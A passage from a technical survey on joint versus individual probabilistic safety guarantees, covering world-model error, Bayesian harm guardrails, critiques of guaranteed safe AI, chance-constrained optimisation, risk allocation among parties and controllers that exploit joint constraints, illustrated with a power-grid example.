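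Over an unlimited period, however, η goes to 100% for any bias, no matter how small. Daca and colleagues prove that no statistical procedure that is sure to finish can use simulation runs to estimate the distance over an unlimited period. An estimate becomes possible if the transition probabilities have a known finite precision. Over a fixed period, repeated observation can also provide an estimate.

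The event that distinguishes the two coins is a long-run count of heads, which may have nothing to do with safety. Because η bounds the error for every event, it can greatly overstate the error in the probability that some party's constraint is violated. A developer who can bound the error for that event alone can use the smaller number in the joint bound.

How the developer measures the one-step error also matters. Bian and Abate show that a common, looser definition of approximate similarity between states gives no useful protection, because the error in the probability of reaching a given state can approach 100% in two steps even when e is tiny.

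Many world models are learned from data, and their training loss can sometimes be used to bound η. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) studies a shield, a component that overrides an agent's unsafe actions, and uses Pinsker's inequality to show that η is at most √(KL/2). Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. Ensuring that η is at most 2% in this way requires a divergence of at most 0.0008. But a low average loss on past data ensures this only if future conditions resemble that data.

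### When several models are plausible

Instead of attaching an error to one model, a verifier can work with a set of candidate models and require the guarantee to hold in all of them. If the real world is in the set, no η is needed. The verifier must then choose when to take the worst case. It can do so once, for the joint probability, or separately for each party. Writing P_θ for the probability under candidate model θ,

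max over θ of P_θ(V_1 ∪ … ∪ V_m) ≤ (max over θ of P_θ(V_1)) + … + (max over θ of P_θ(V_m))

This holds because, under any one model, the union bound limits the joint probability to the sum of the individual ones, and none of these exceeds that party's own worst case. The right-hand side can be much larger, because each party's worst case may come from a different model. Suppose there are three parties and three candidate models, and each model puts a different party at risk:

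| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Any party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Model B | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Worst case | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each of the three parties is right to plan for a 10% risk, but no candidate model puts more than one party at risk. The worst-case chance of any failure is therefore 10%, although the three individual worst cases add up to 30%. With 20 parties and 20 such models, the individual worst cases would add up to 200%, while the worst-case chance of any failure would still be 10%.

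The verifier can avoid this loss without calculating any joint probabilities by first adding up the individual probabilities within each model and then taking the largest total. In the example each total is 10%, so the limit is exact. A regulator who receives only the individual worst cases cannot calculate these totals.

The gap closes if the unknowns are separate. Suppose each party's risk depends on its own switch, which may be faulty, and all three switches could be faulty at once. The set then includes a model in which all three parties have a 10% risk. If their failures are mutually exclusive, the chance of at least one failure under that model is 30%. The sets that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for human behaviour are of this kind, because the specification must hold for every combination of what different people might do.

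### Bayesian bounds on harm

A set of candidate models does not distinguish far-fetched models from likely ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use data to decide which candidate world models, or "theories", still deserve attention. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which the system updates by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. The updated weight is the theory's posterior weight.

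One of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. Going with the majority is risky because the right theory may be in the minority. Following the most pessimistic theory is safe but may block every action. The bounds instead follow the most pessimistic theory among those that the data still leave plausible.

In the simplest setting, observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The system picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no greater than the one this theory predicts. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

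The more general result allows observations to depend on earlier ones, as they do when a system's own actions affect what it observes. It uses a set of theories, chosen by ranking all theories by posterior weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. With posterior weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% and α = 5%, the first three theories stay and the fourth drops out. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in this set at all times, so the highest harm probability in the set is an upper limit on the true one.

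The proof relies on the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight not rising on average. The chance that this inverse ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory keeps at least δ times its prior weight, which is more than α, so it stays in the set.

The result assumes that one of the theories is exactly true, that this theory has a positive prior weight, and that the user knows a lower limit on that weight, which is needed to choose α. The third assumption is hard to satisfy when there are many theories. Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and dies if a reward exceeds a threshold. The hidden state is one of 1,024 equally likely vectors, so a δ of 5% requires α to be below 0.005%.

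In 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, guardrails with α near zero rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With α near one they rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. A guardrail that used the average of the theories' predictions allowed no deaths at strict thresholds but many at looser ones. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent deaths when it accepted a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of death. The bound limits the harm from one decision, so a guarantee for a whole period must combine the risk from every step.

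With m possible harms instead of one, δ does not increase. Whether the true theory stays in the set does not depend on which harm the system evaluates, so one δ covers all parties, times and contexts. Suppose a guardrail allows a decision only if every theory in the set puts each of 20 parties' risks at 0.05% or less. The chance that the decision harms anyone is then at most 20 × 0.05% + δ. With δ = 2%, this is the 3% from the earlier calculation, whereas adding δ for each party would again give 41%. The guardrail can get a tighter bound by calculating, under each theory, the chance that at least one party is harmed and taking the maximum, which avoids adding worst cases from different theories.

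Adding parties does have another drawback, because each theory must predict every party's harm, so there are more theories and each has less prior weight. If the truth about each of 20 parties is one of ten equally likely possibilities, the true combination has a prior weight of 10⁻²⁰. For δ = 1%, α must then be below 10⁻²², so almost any theory would stay in the set until the data overwhelmingly contradicted it.

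Later work moved towards building the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. It would also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because probabilities conditional on such a premise are unreliable.

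Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones with a similar training loss, and the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both are small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

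This guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, not to the real world. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by missing data. That exclusion is the main problem for the grid, because an honest predictor that has never encountered the dangerous kind of cold evening could underestimate the risk to all 20 parties at once. The theorem also covers only one predictor, and the paper leaves interactions between several to future work.

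### When nobody knows η

The accounting rule is useful only if someone can quantify η. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that this is possible outside closed, well-understood systems. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that at best we will get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

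Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure chance of roughly 40%. For AI threats that involve human bodies, Dickson considers accurate models out of reach for now. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a person has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

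Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework has "just moved" the problem, since the developer must now show that the world model matches reality. He would rather study specific threats directly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe a similar difficulty with autonomous vehicles. Assurance needs an accurate model of the surroundings, but a machine-learned perception system builds that model, and on the view they outline, nobody can assure its accuracy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on a world model's predictions did not steadily make language-model agents safer. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the extra checks could reduce the number of tasks the agents completed.

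Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whenever it does. The verifier can therefore use a set of possibilities wide enough to contain the truth, which removes the need for η. The resulting bound is looser, since a wider set has a worse worst case. In the comments on the same piece, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that such sets can be both sound and informative. Neither side has a demonstration for an open-ended environment, so they disagree about what future work will show.

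Ammann also proposes monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a cautious backup policy when observations depart from the model. This should catch large errors, but another result of Bian and Abate shows that small ones are much harder to detect. If η is 2% and a fair coin decides whether an observer watches a day of the model or a day of reality, even the best observer guesses correctly only 51% of the time. Yet an error of that size raises the joint limit from 1% to 3%.

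Shorter periods reduce η more reliably. In one design that Ammann describes, a verifier checks only that an advanced controller keeps the system in states from which a simpler backup controller can recover, looking as little as two steps ahead. The long-run guarantee then depends on the backup controller and on the accuracy of its model.

Of the replies, narrowing the specification does the most to make η knowable. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answers the DNA objection in the same comments by proposing that a synthesis machine make only sequences on an approved list. The verifier then needs a model of the machine and its possible attackers, and a biosafety board decides which sequences harm people. On the grid, a similarly narrow specification might guarantee each party a minimum voltage at its meter, without covering what happens inside the hospital. The proof covers less, but engineers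 can measure the model's error against years of meter readings.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but η may still be large. A developer who cannot justify a value for η can still publish the joint limit as 1% + η, so that each party can judge how large η would have to be to make the guarantee worthless.

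## Choosing a policy under joint and individual chance constraints

Before a verifier can check a policy, the developer has to find one, and usually wants the policy that performs best while satisfying the parties' constraints. The choice between individual and joint guarantees affects how hard this search is, how well the resulting policy performs and which parties bear the risk.

### The two optimisation problems

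Let x stand for the decisions the developer controls, such as how much supply to reserve for each party, and let ξ stand for everything uncertain, such as demand and the weather. Party i's shortfall, f_i(x, ξ), is positive when its constraint breaks and zero or negative when it holds. With individual guarantees, the developer's problem is to

minimise cost(x) subject to P(f_i(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε_i for every i

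With a joint guarantee, it is to

minimise cost(x) subject to P(f_i(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for all i) ≥ 1 − ε

Geng and Xie trace the first chance-constrained program to Charnes and colleagues in 1958, with further work by Charnes and Cooper in 1959. They cite Miller and Wagner's 1965 paper for the joint version.

All the parties have enough supply exactly when the worst-off party does. The joint constraint is therefore the same as a single constraint on the largest of the m shortfalls:

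P(max(f_1(x, ξ), …, f_m(x, ξ)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

A joint constraint can be written as a single constraint on the largest shortfall, but it is usually much harder to handle than an individual constraint. If each shortfall is a linear function of normally distributed quantities, each one is normal too, and a textbook formula gives the probability that it exceeds zero. The largest of several such shortfalls is generally not normal, and no comparable formula exists for it.

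### Why one constraint is easier than many

Suppose party i's demand is normal with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and the developer reserves x_i for it. Party i's individual constraint then becomes

x_i ≥ μ_i + z_i σ_i

where z_i is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε_i. For a 5% risk, z_i is 1.64. The probability has disappeared, and what remains is an ordinary linear inequality with a safety margin of z_i standard deviations.

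The decisions may also change the amount of uncertainty, for example if x sets the share of a wind farm's output that each party receives. Kataoka showed in 1963 that the constraint is still manageable in this case. The problem is convex as long as ε_i is at most 50%, which means any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. An algorithm that keeps improving a plan in a convex problem cannot get stuck at one that is only locally best.

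Prékopa proved in the 1970s that a joint constraint is also convex when the uncertain quantities have a log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm, like the normal, uniform and exponential distributions) and the decisions do not multiply them. The plan halfway between two others then protects everyone with a probability at least as high as the geometric mean of their probabilities. If both plans protect everyone with at least 99% probability, so does the plan halfway between them. This is true however strongly the parties' demands are correlated.

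Without such a distribution, convexity can fail even in small problems. Suppose the hospital and the cold store normally need 1 MW each. On 1% of days the hospital needs 2 MW, and on a different 1% of days the cold store does. Under a joint limit of 1%, the developer may reserve 2 MW for the hospital and 1 MW for the cold store, or the reverse. Averaging the two plans reserves 1.5 MW for each, which fails one party or the other on 2% of days.

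The developer therefore has to decide which bad days to cover and which to leave uncovered, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of 20 parties has its own 1% of extreme days and the joint limit is 5%, there are 15,504 ways to choose the five parties to leave uncovered. If the costs of covering each party add up, the developer can leave out the five that cost the most, but this shortcut doesn't work when each extreme day affects a different group of parties and the costs interact.

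Geng and Xie distinguish two difficulties. The first is that checking whether a plan meets a joint constraint requires a high-dimensional integral, which is NP-hard to compute in general. The second is that the set of acceptable plans is usually not convex, even when the probabilities are easy to calculate. They cite results showing that the general problem is strongly NP-hard and, from Ahmed in 2018, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within any constant factor of the optimum unless P = NP. Log-concave joint constraints avoid the second difficulty but not the first. An individual constraint with normal uncertainty avoids both, and Geng and Xie suggest that it might be the only case that does.

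These results are about the hardest instances of the problem, and developers rarely need the exact optimum. They usually use the union bound to replace the joint constraint with individual ones whose limits add up to ε, though the resulting plan may be worse than the optimal one.

### What an equal split costs

Geng and Xie call a plan conservative if its violation probability is far below the limit or if its cost is far above the optimum. A plan with a violation probability far below the limit can still cost only slightly more than the optimum, because cost depends on the safety margin, which may grow much more slowly than the risk shrinks.

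Suppose the developer splits a total risk of 5% equally among m parties. The table shows the margin each party needs, in standard deviations of its own demand. The third column assumes normal demand. The fourth assumes that the developer knows only the mean and variance of demand, so the margin comes from the one-sided Chebyshev (Cantelli) inequality and is √((1 − δ)/δ) for a risk share of δ.

| Parties | Risk share per party | Margin if demand is normal | Margin if only mean and variance are known |
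|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2.81 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 44.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 141 |

If a party's demand averages 100 kW with a standard deviation of 10 kW, going from one party to 100 raises the reserve for that party from 116 kW to 133 kW if demand is normally distributed, and from 144 kW to 547 kW if the reserve must hold for any distribution.

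The difference comes from the tails of the distribution. A normal tail falls so fast that dividing the risk by 100 only doubles the margin. The Chebyshev margin grows roughly with the square root of the number of parties, because it must allow for a distribution whose whole variance comes from rare, very large peaks. For example, a party's demand could jump to 44.7 standard deviations above its mean on 0.05% of days and stay just below the mean on all the others. If 100 parties have their peaks on different days, a slightly smaller margin would leave someone short on 5% of days. The equal split is therefore no more cautious than necessary if the developer knows only each party's mean and variance, and the margin is large because the developer doesn't know the tails.

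Enforcing the joint limit with the union bound can also require a larger margin than necessary in the normal case. If all 100 demands rise and fall together, a margin of 1.64 is enough for everyone, but the union bound gives 3.29, about twice as much. If the demands are independent, the exact margin is 3.28, so the union bound's margin is only slightly larger than needed.

Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, call the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality significantly conservative when disturbances are normally distributed. *Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* uses the inequality when the controller knows only the disturbances' mean and variance, and splits the risk unevenly to reduce the conservatism.

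The smaller margin from the normal model depends on accurate tails, and errors in the tails matter more when each party's share of the allowed risk is small. Suppose the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the model's. A single party with a 5% limit then has a true risk of 6.7%. With 100 parties at 0.05% each, every party's true risk is about 0.14%, so the union bound on the chance of violating any party's constraint rises from 5% to about 14%.

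### Dividing the risk unevenly

Some parties cost more to protect than others, so splitting the allowed risk equally is seldom cheapest. Suppose a pumping station and a bus depot share a total risk of 5%. Both have normally distributed demand, but each standard deviation of reserve costs 10 for the station, because it is at the end of a long line, and 1 for the depot. If each gets 2.5% of the risk, both need 1.96 standard deviations of reserve, and the total cost is 21.6. The cheapest split gives the station 4.68% and the depot 0.32%, and costs 19.5, nearly 10% less.

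Each party's share of the risk is also an individual guarantee. The cheapest split gives the pumping station 14 times as much risk as the depot, only because the station is expensive to protect. The developer can limit this imbalance by capping each party's share, which adds only a simple linear constraint. A cap of 4% still keeps about 84% of the saving, and a cap of 3% keeps about a third.

Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), proposed treating the risk as a resource to divide among constraints. They were planning the movements of vehicles, where constraints multiply over time as well. For 20 parties and 48 half-hours there would be 960 constraints, and an equal split of a 1% joint limit would give each about 0.001%, or a margin of 4.26 standard deviations. Their method adjusts the shares in six steps:

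1. Give every constraint an equal share of the total risk.
2. Turn each share into a safety margin and solve the resulting ordinary optimisation problem.
3. Calculate how much risk the solution runs at each constraint. A constraint is active if it uses its whole share, and inactive if it does not.
4. Stop if all the constraints are active or all are inactive.
5. Reduce the share of each inactive constraint part of the way towards the risk that it really uses.
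6. Divide the released risk equally among the active constraints and return to step 2.

The process also ends when the cost stops falling. In their MIT course note *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ayton and Levine (2016) explain risk allocation with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of a crash. If the car keeps the same distance from the walls all the way round, it wastes most of that risk on the straights. The fastest plan stays in the middle of the road there and uses the risk at the corner, where cutting close saves time.

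Suppose the 20 parties on the grid have a joint limit of 1%, and each starts with 0.05%. In the first solution, 15 of them use only 0.01% each, perhaps because they have spare capacity, and the other five use their whole share. If step 5 moves the shares of the 15 inactive parties halfway to what they used, each drops to 0.03%, which frees 0.3% in total. Each of the five active parties gains 0.06% to reach 0.11%. Their margin falls from 3.29 to 3.06 standard deviations, and the shares still add up to 1%.

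The cost cannot rise from one round to the next, because the previous solution still satisfies all the new margins. For linear systems with normal disturbances, Ono and Williams prove that finding the best shares is a convex problem if the cost is convex and the total risk is at most 50%. They report that the method comes much closer to the optimum than an older one based on ellipsoids, and runs substantially faster than a sampling method that cannot guarantee that the risk limit is met with finitely many samples.

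But the method does not always reach the optimum. Ono and Williams point out that a plan can have all its constraints active without being optimal. For example, when the pumping station and the bus depot have equal shares, the cheapest reserve uses each party's full 2.5%, so both constraints are active and the method stops in its first round, at a cost of 21.6 instead of 19.5.

Finding the best shares is harder when the developer also chooses how the controller reacts to disturbances, because the safety margin then depends on a product of the two choices. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg write that the usual approach, which alternates between optimizing the shares and the reactions, may not converge even to a local optimum. They instead list possible reaction rules in advance, and a solver selects one rule and sets the shares in the same calculation. An approximation of the normal margin keeps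 the problem convex for each rule.

### Agents that buy risk

Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, divide the risk through a simulated market, which finds the optimum in the example where the six-step method stops too early. Each agent can reduce its own cost by taking more risk, but has to buy that risk at a price p. An agent with cost J_i(δ_i) chooses the share δ_i that minimises

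J_i(δ_i) + p δ_i

The supply is the total risk that the user allows. A central program announces a price for risk, and each agent replies with the amount it would take at that price. The program raises the price if total demand exceeds the supply and lowers it if demand falls short, repeating until the two are equal.

In the example, with equal shares of the risk, one extra percentage point would save the station about 1.71, and giving up a point would cost the depot about 0.17, so both can gain from a trade. At a price of 1.5 per point, the station would buy 2.9% and the depot 0.2%. That is only 3.1% of the available 5%, so the price falls to about 1.02, where the station would buy 4.68% and the depot 0.32%. This price is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit on total risk, so the developer can also read from it how much money one more percentage point would save.

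Economists have long known this process as tâtonnement, but simple price adjustments can be slow or fail to settle. Ono and Williams use Brent's method, a standard algorithm for finding the root of an equation, which is certain to find the price as long as total demand changes continuously with it. They compared average running times over ten random problems for each number of agents:

| Agents | One central optimisation | Market with simple price steps | Market with Brent's method |
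|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

The times leave out the communication delays that a real network would add in every round. The central program typically uses less than 0.1% of the total computing time. *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon optimal control for multi-agent systems* (Williams and Ono, 2010) proves that the market gives exactly the same solution as the central optimisation. That solution is only the best one under the union bound, since the shares add up to the limit however much the failures overlap.

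Two assumptions limit what this market could do for the parties on a grid. The 2009 paper assumes that only the shared risk limit connects the agents, but parties who draw on the same supply also compete for power, so the method would need a second price, for power. The paper also assumes that the agents are parts of one system with a common goal, such as a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fighting a forest fire. The tanker takes more of the risk by flying low because that does the most good for the mission, and nobody pays its owner for doing so.

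Real parties have different interests. If the operator keeps the savings from a smaller reserve and the pumping station bears the shortages, the market price is a good deal only for the operator. If the parties report how much risk they want, they also have a reason to misreport it.

### Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

Unlike the union bound, another common approximation can account for how failures overlap, because it works with the largest shortfall directly. It requires the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of that shortfall over the worst ε share of outcomes, to be zero or less. An ordinary chance constraint only requires the shortfall at the edge of that share to be zero or less. The average over the share is at least as large as the shortfall at its edge, so any plan that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint. The CVaR constraint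 is convex whenever each shortfall is a convex function of the decisions.

Because CVaR averages how bad the failures are, it asks for more than a chance constraint does. For one normal demand and a limit of 5%, it requires a margin of 2.06 standard deviations instead of 1.64, which brings the true risk down to about 2%. With 100 parties, equal standard deviations and a joint limit of 5%, the approximations compare as follows:

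| Margin per party, in standard deviations | Demands rise and fall together | Demands independent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact joint constraint | 1.64 | 3.28 |
| Union bound, equal split | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| CVaR of the largest shortfall | 2.06 | 3.55 |

CVaR is much cheaper than the union bound when the parties share one cause of failure, and more expensive when they fail separately.

To use CVaR in this way, the developer has to know the distribution of the largest shortfall, which depends on how the parties' demands are related. Chen, Sim, Sun and Teo proposed a joint bound in 2010 that avoids this. It relies on an old inequality for the largest of several numbers, which holds for any level r:

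max(y_1, …, y_m) ≤ r + max(y_1 − r, 0) + … + max(y_m − r, 0)

The largest shortfall exceeds r by no more than the sum of all the parties' excesses over r. The average of the largest shortfall is therefore at most r plus the sum of each party's average excess over r, and each term in that sum involves only one party. The developer can choose r to make this limit as tight as possible. The developer can also multiply each party's shortfall by a positive factor, which changes its weight in the average but not whether a shortfall occurs.

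According to Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, the 2010 paper showed that the union bound can give poor results even when the allowed risk is divided among the constraints in the best possible way. It also showed that CVaR, with well-chosen scaling factors, can do better when the developer knows only means and variances. The 2018 paper also reports that Zymler and colleagues proved in 2013 that CVaR with the best scaling factors is exact in that setting. But finding those factors is a non-convex problem, so the difficulty of the original joint constraint remains.

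Chen and colleagues study a different kind of uncertainty, in which the developer has recorded data and wants the limit to hold for every distribution close to that data. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distributions within a chosen distance θ of the data form a Wasserstein ball.

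For a fixed plan, the worst distribution in the ball is easy to find by moving the recorded days closest to failure first, until the total movement reaches the ball's limit. Suppose that two of 100 recorded days already contain a failure, and that the three next closest would need 1, 2 and 3 kW of extra demand to fail. If the ball allows an average movement of 0.05 kW per day, the total limit is 5 kW. Moving the first two of those three days to failure uses 3 kW, and the remaining 2 kW is enough to move two thirds of the third day's probability. The worst-case probability of a failure is therefore (2 + 2 + 2/3)/100, or about 4.67%.

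For a joint constraint, a day's distance to failure is the shortest distance at which any party fails, and the worst-case calculation uses the allowance once. If the developer instead calculates a worst case for each party and adds up the results, each calculation uses the whole allowance. The same loss arises when each party's worst case comes from a different candidate model.

Chen and colleagues reformulate both kinds of constraint exactly, as problems with some yes-or-no variables that standard software can solve. For the joint kind, this works when the decisions do not scale the uncertainty. They use these reformulations to show that CVaR and the union bound can both give solutions much worse than the true optimum, and that neither is better in general. Xie and Ahmed make the stronger claim that an approximation can be arbitrarily poor. According to Chen and colleagues, that claim applies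 to CVaR and the scenario method (which requires the plan to succeed on a sample of random cases) when θ is zero, meaning the developer trusts the data exactly.

For example, suppose 20 parties each need 1 MW on 99 of 100 recorded days and 99 MW on the remaining day, and the joint risk limit is 2%. The smallest reserve that meets this limit is 1 MW per party, or 20 MW in total, which accepts shortfalls on the extreme day. Under the union bound, each party that goes short on that day uses 1% of the risk limit, so at most two parties can reserve 1 MW and the other 18 need 99 MW each, for a total of 1,784 MW. CVaR averages the largest shortfalls on the two worst days, which requires 50 MW per party, or 1,000 MW in total. If the extreme day required ten times as much power, both approximations would reserve about ten times as much, while the exact plan would still reserve 20 MW.

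These numbers are artificial, and the losses in the power-planning study by Singh and Watson were only a few per cent. The exact plan saves money by leaving all 20 parties without enough power on the same day. Once one party fails in a run, a joint constraint does not count further failures in that run, so the optimum tends to concentrate failures in as few runs as possible. The union-bound plan is 89 times more expensive, but it protects 18 of the parties on the extreme day.

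### Policies that act step by step

A grid controller acts every half-hour and can react to what has happened. If the joint limit covers the whole day, its best action may depend on the past as well as the present. For example, two runs may have the same battery charge, weather and demand at noon, but in one of them a party lost its supply at nine. That run already counts as a violation, whatever the controller does in the afternoon. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that the optimal policy under a joint constraint may therefore depend on the history of the run, and may even have to choose some actions at random.

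A planner can add one binary variable to the state instead of tracking the whole history. The variable starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first violation. Its average at the end of the day, over all runs, is the probability that no party suffered a violation. The joint constraint then becomes a limit on an average, which a constrained Markov decision process can handle.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore objected in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that constrained Markov decision processes can limit only the expected value of a cost, not the probability of a violation. The extra variable answers this objection because it lets the probability of a violation be written as the expected value of a cost.

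The planner gives each run a bonus λ if it ends without a violation, then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost minus expected bonus. It can find this policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. If the policy is not safe enough, the planner increases λ, and if it is safer than necessary, the planner reduces λ. Sometimes one value of λ gives a policy that falls short of the required safety level and a slightly larger value gives one well above it. The planner can then choose between the two policies at random at the start of each run, with odds that meet the required level exactly. This is one reason why an optimal policy may have to randomise.

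However many parties there are, a joint constraint requires the planner to track only one yes/no variable, which records whether any party has suffered a violation. With separate limits for 20 parties, the planner needs one such variable for each party, which gives about a million combinations.

Many controllers avoid this by replanning at every step over a short horizon, a technique called model predictive control. Each new plan can meet its own chance constraint, but *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* points out that this makes it difficult to tell how often the controller violates the constraints over a whole run.

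### Controllers that fail on purpose

An optimiser allowed to fail in 1% of runs will place those failures where they most improve the objective. If failed runs score better on the objective than successful ones, the optimal policy may break a constraint it could have kept. Several earlier papers reported this effect, and *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses it and proposes a remedy.

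The simplest example has one decision. Doing nothing has a cost of 0 and always violates the constraint. Acting has a cost of 1 and keeps the system safe half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%. The lowest-cost policy that meets this requirement tosses a coin and acts only on heads, so it is safe in exactly 25% of runs at an average cost of 0.5. A policy that always acts would be safe in 50% of runs, and each safe run has a cost of 1 under both policies. The coin toss lowers the average cost only because the controller does nothing in half the runs.

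Schmid and colleagues also simulated a small delivery vehicle with unreliable steering. It had 15 time steps to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The aim was to minimize the total commanded speed, roughly the energy used, while succeeding in at least 60% of runs. They calculated policies for four obstacle layouts and simulated each policy 1,000 times. Under the standard joint constraint, the vehicle stayed near its starting point and saved energy in many of the failed runs. In the successful runs, it took long, cautious routes.

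The remedy is to minimise only the cost of runs that succeed. The energy used by a vehicle that fails to arrive, or the fuel saved by an aeroplane that crashes, should not count in the policy's favour. The table compares the average costs per run:

| Layout | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, remedy | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
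| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

With the remedy, the cost of successful runs fell by between 1% and 24%. The vehicle still failed sometimes, but now because it took shortcuts close to the obstacles and hit one. The average cost over all runs, which the standard policy minimises, rose by 20% to 27% in three layouts and by 1% in the fourth.

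The standard policy also gains nothing useful from a looser limit. In the layout with a slit, Schmid and colleagues varied the required safety and found that the cost of successful runs did not change. Accepting more risk only increased the number of runs in which the vehicle stayed where it was. With the remedy, accepting more risk lowered the average cost of successful runs from 17.0 at 96% safety to 14.6 at 64%, because the vehicle could take the slit instead of going round.

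In the exact formulation, Schmid and colleagues let the optimiser leave out expensive successful runs as well as failed ones, as long as the runs it counts still reach the required probability of safety. If it left out only failed runs, it could lower its average cost by turning expensive successes into failures. Under the exact rule, an expensive run has no effect on the objective whether it succeeds or fails, so the optimiser has no reason to make it fail. Several policies can be equally good under this rule, and a second optimisation selects the safest of them.

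The planner must also track the cost so far, because the final cost determines whether the run counts. For the vehicle, this meant dividing position and cost into 562,500 combinations, which took 80 to 110 seconds to solve for each value of λ. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method would not scale to a large grid. Reinforcement learning can handle larger systems, but in these tests it took 91 to 132 minutes and gave worse results than dynamic programming in three of the four layouts. All the experiments simulated one vehicle in two dimensions.

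Schmid and colleagues object to the standard formulation only when violations are catastrophic or irreversible. It is reasonable for a building that is allowed to reach 26 °C instead of 23 °C on some summer days, because it makes sense to choose the days when cooling is most expensive.

An electricity controller has the same incentive, since cutting off a party saves the cost of supplying it. If the joint limit is 1% and the cost includes no penalty for lost supply, the cheapest policy may cut off parties on 1% of days even when there is no shortage. It saves more by cutting off all 20 on those days, since the joint limit counts one failure the same as 20. If a fault has already interrupted one party's supply, the controller can also cut off the other 19 without using up any more of the joint limit. Individual limits would restrict this, because each party's limit still applies after another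 party has lost supply. But an individual limit of 1% for every party would still allow the controller to cut off all 20 together on 1% of days.

The remedy removes the reward for cutting off the other parties, but it gives the controller no incentive to protect them, because a run that already contains a violation no longer affects the objective. A developer who cares about those 19 parties has to add a penalty for each party harmed or a separate limit on the chance that many of them are harmed in the same run.

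## Guarantees from samples, shared or private

A developer who cannot write down the distribution of demand, weather and faults may still be able to sample it from records or a simulator. A guarantee based on samples comes with a risk limit ε and a confidence level 1 − β. The risk limit is the largest share of runs in which the policy may break a constraint. If the developer repeated the whole sampling exercise many times, the stated limit would be correct in at least a share 1 − β of the repetitions.

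With many parties, the union bound can be used to split either β or ε among them. Splitting β requires few extra samples, but splitting ε requires many more.

### Testing a finished policy

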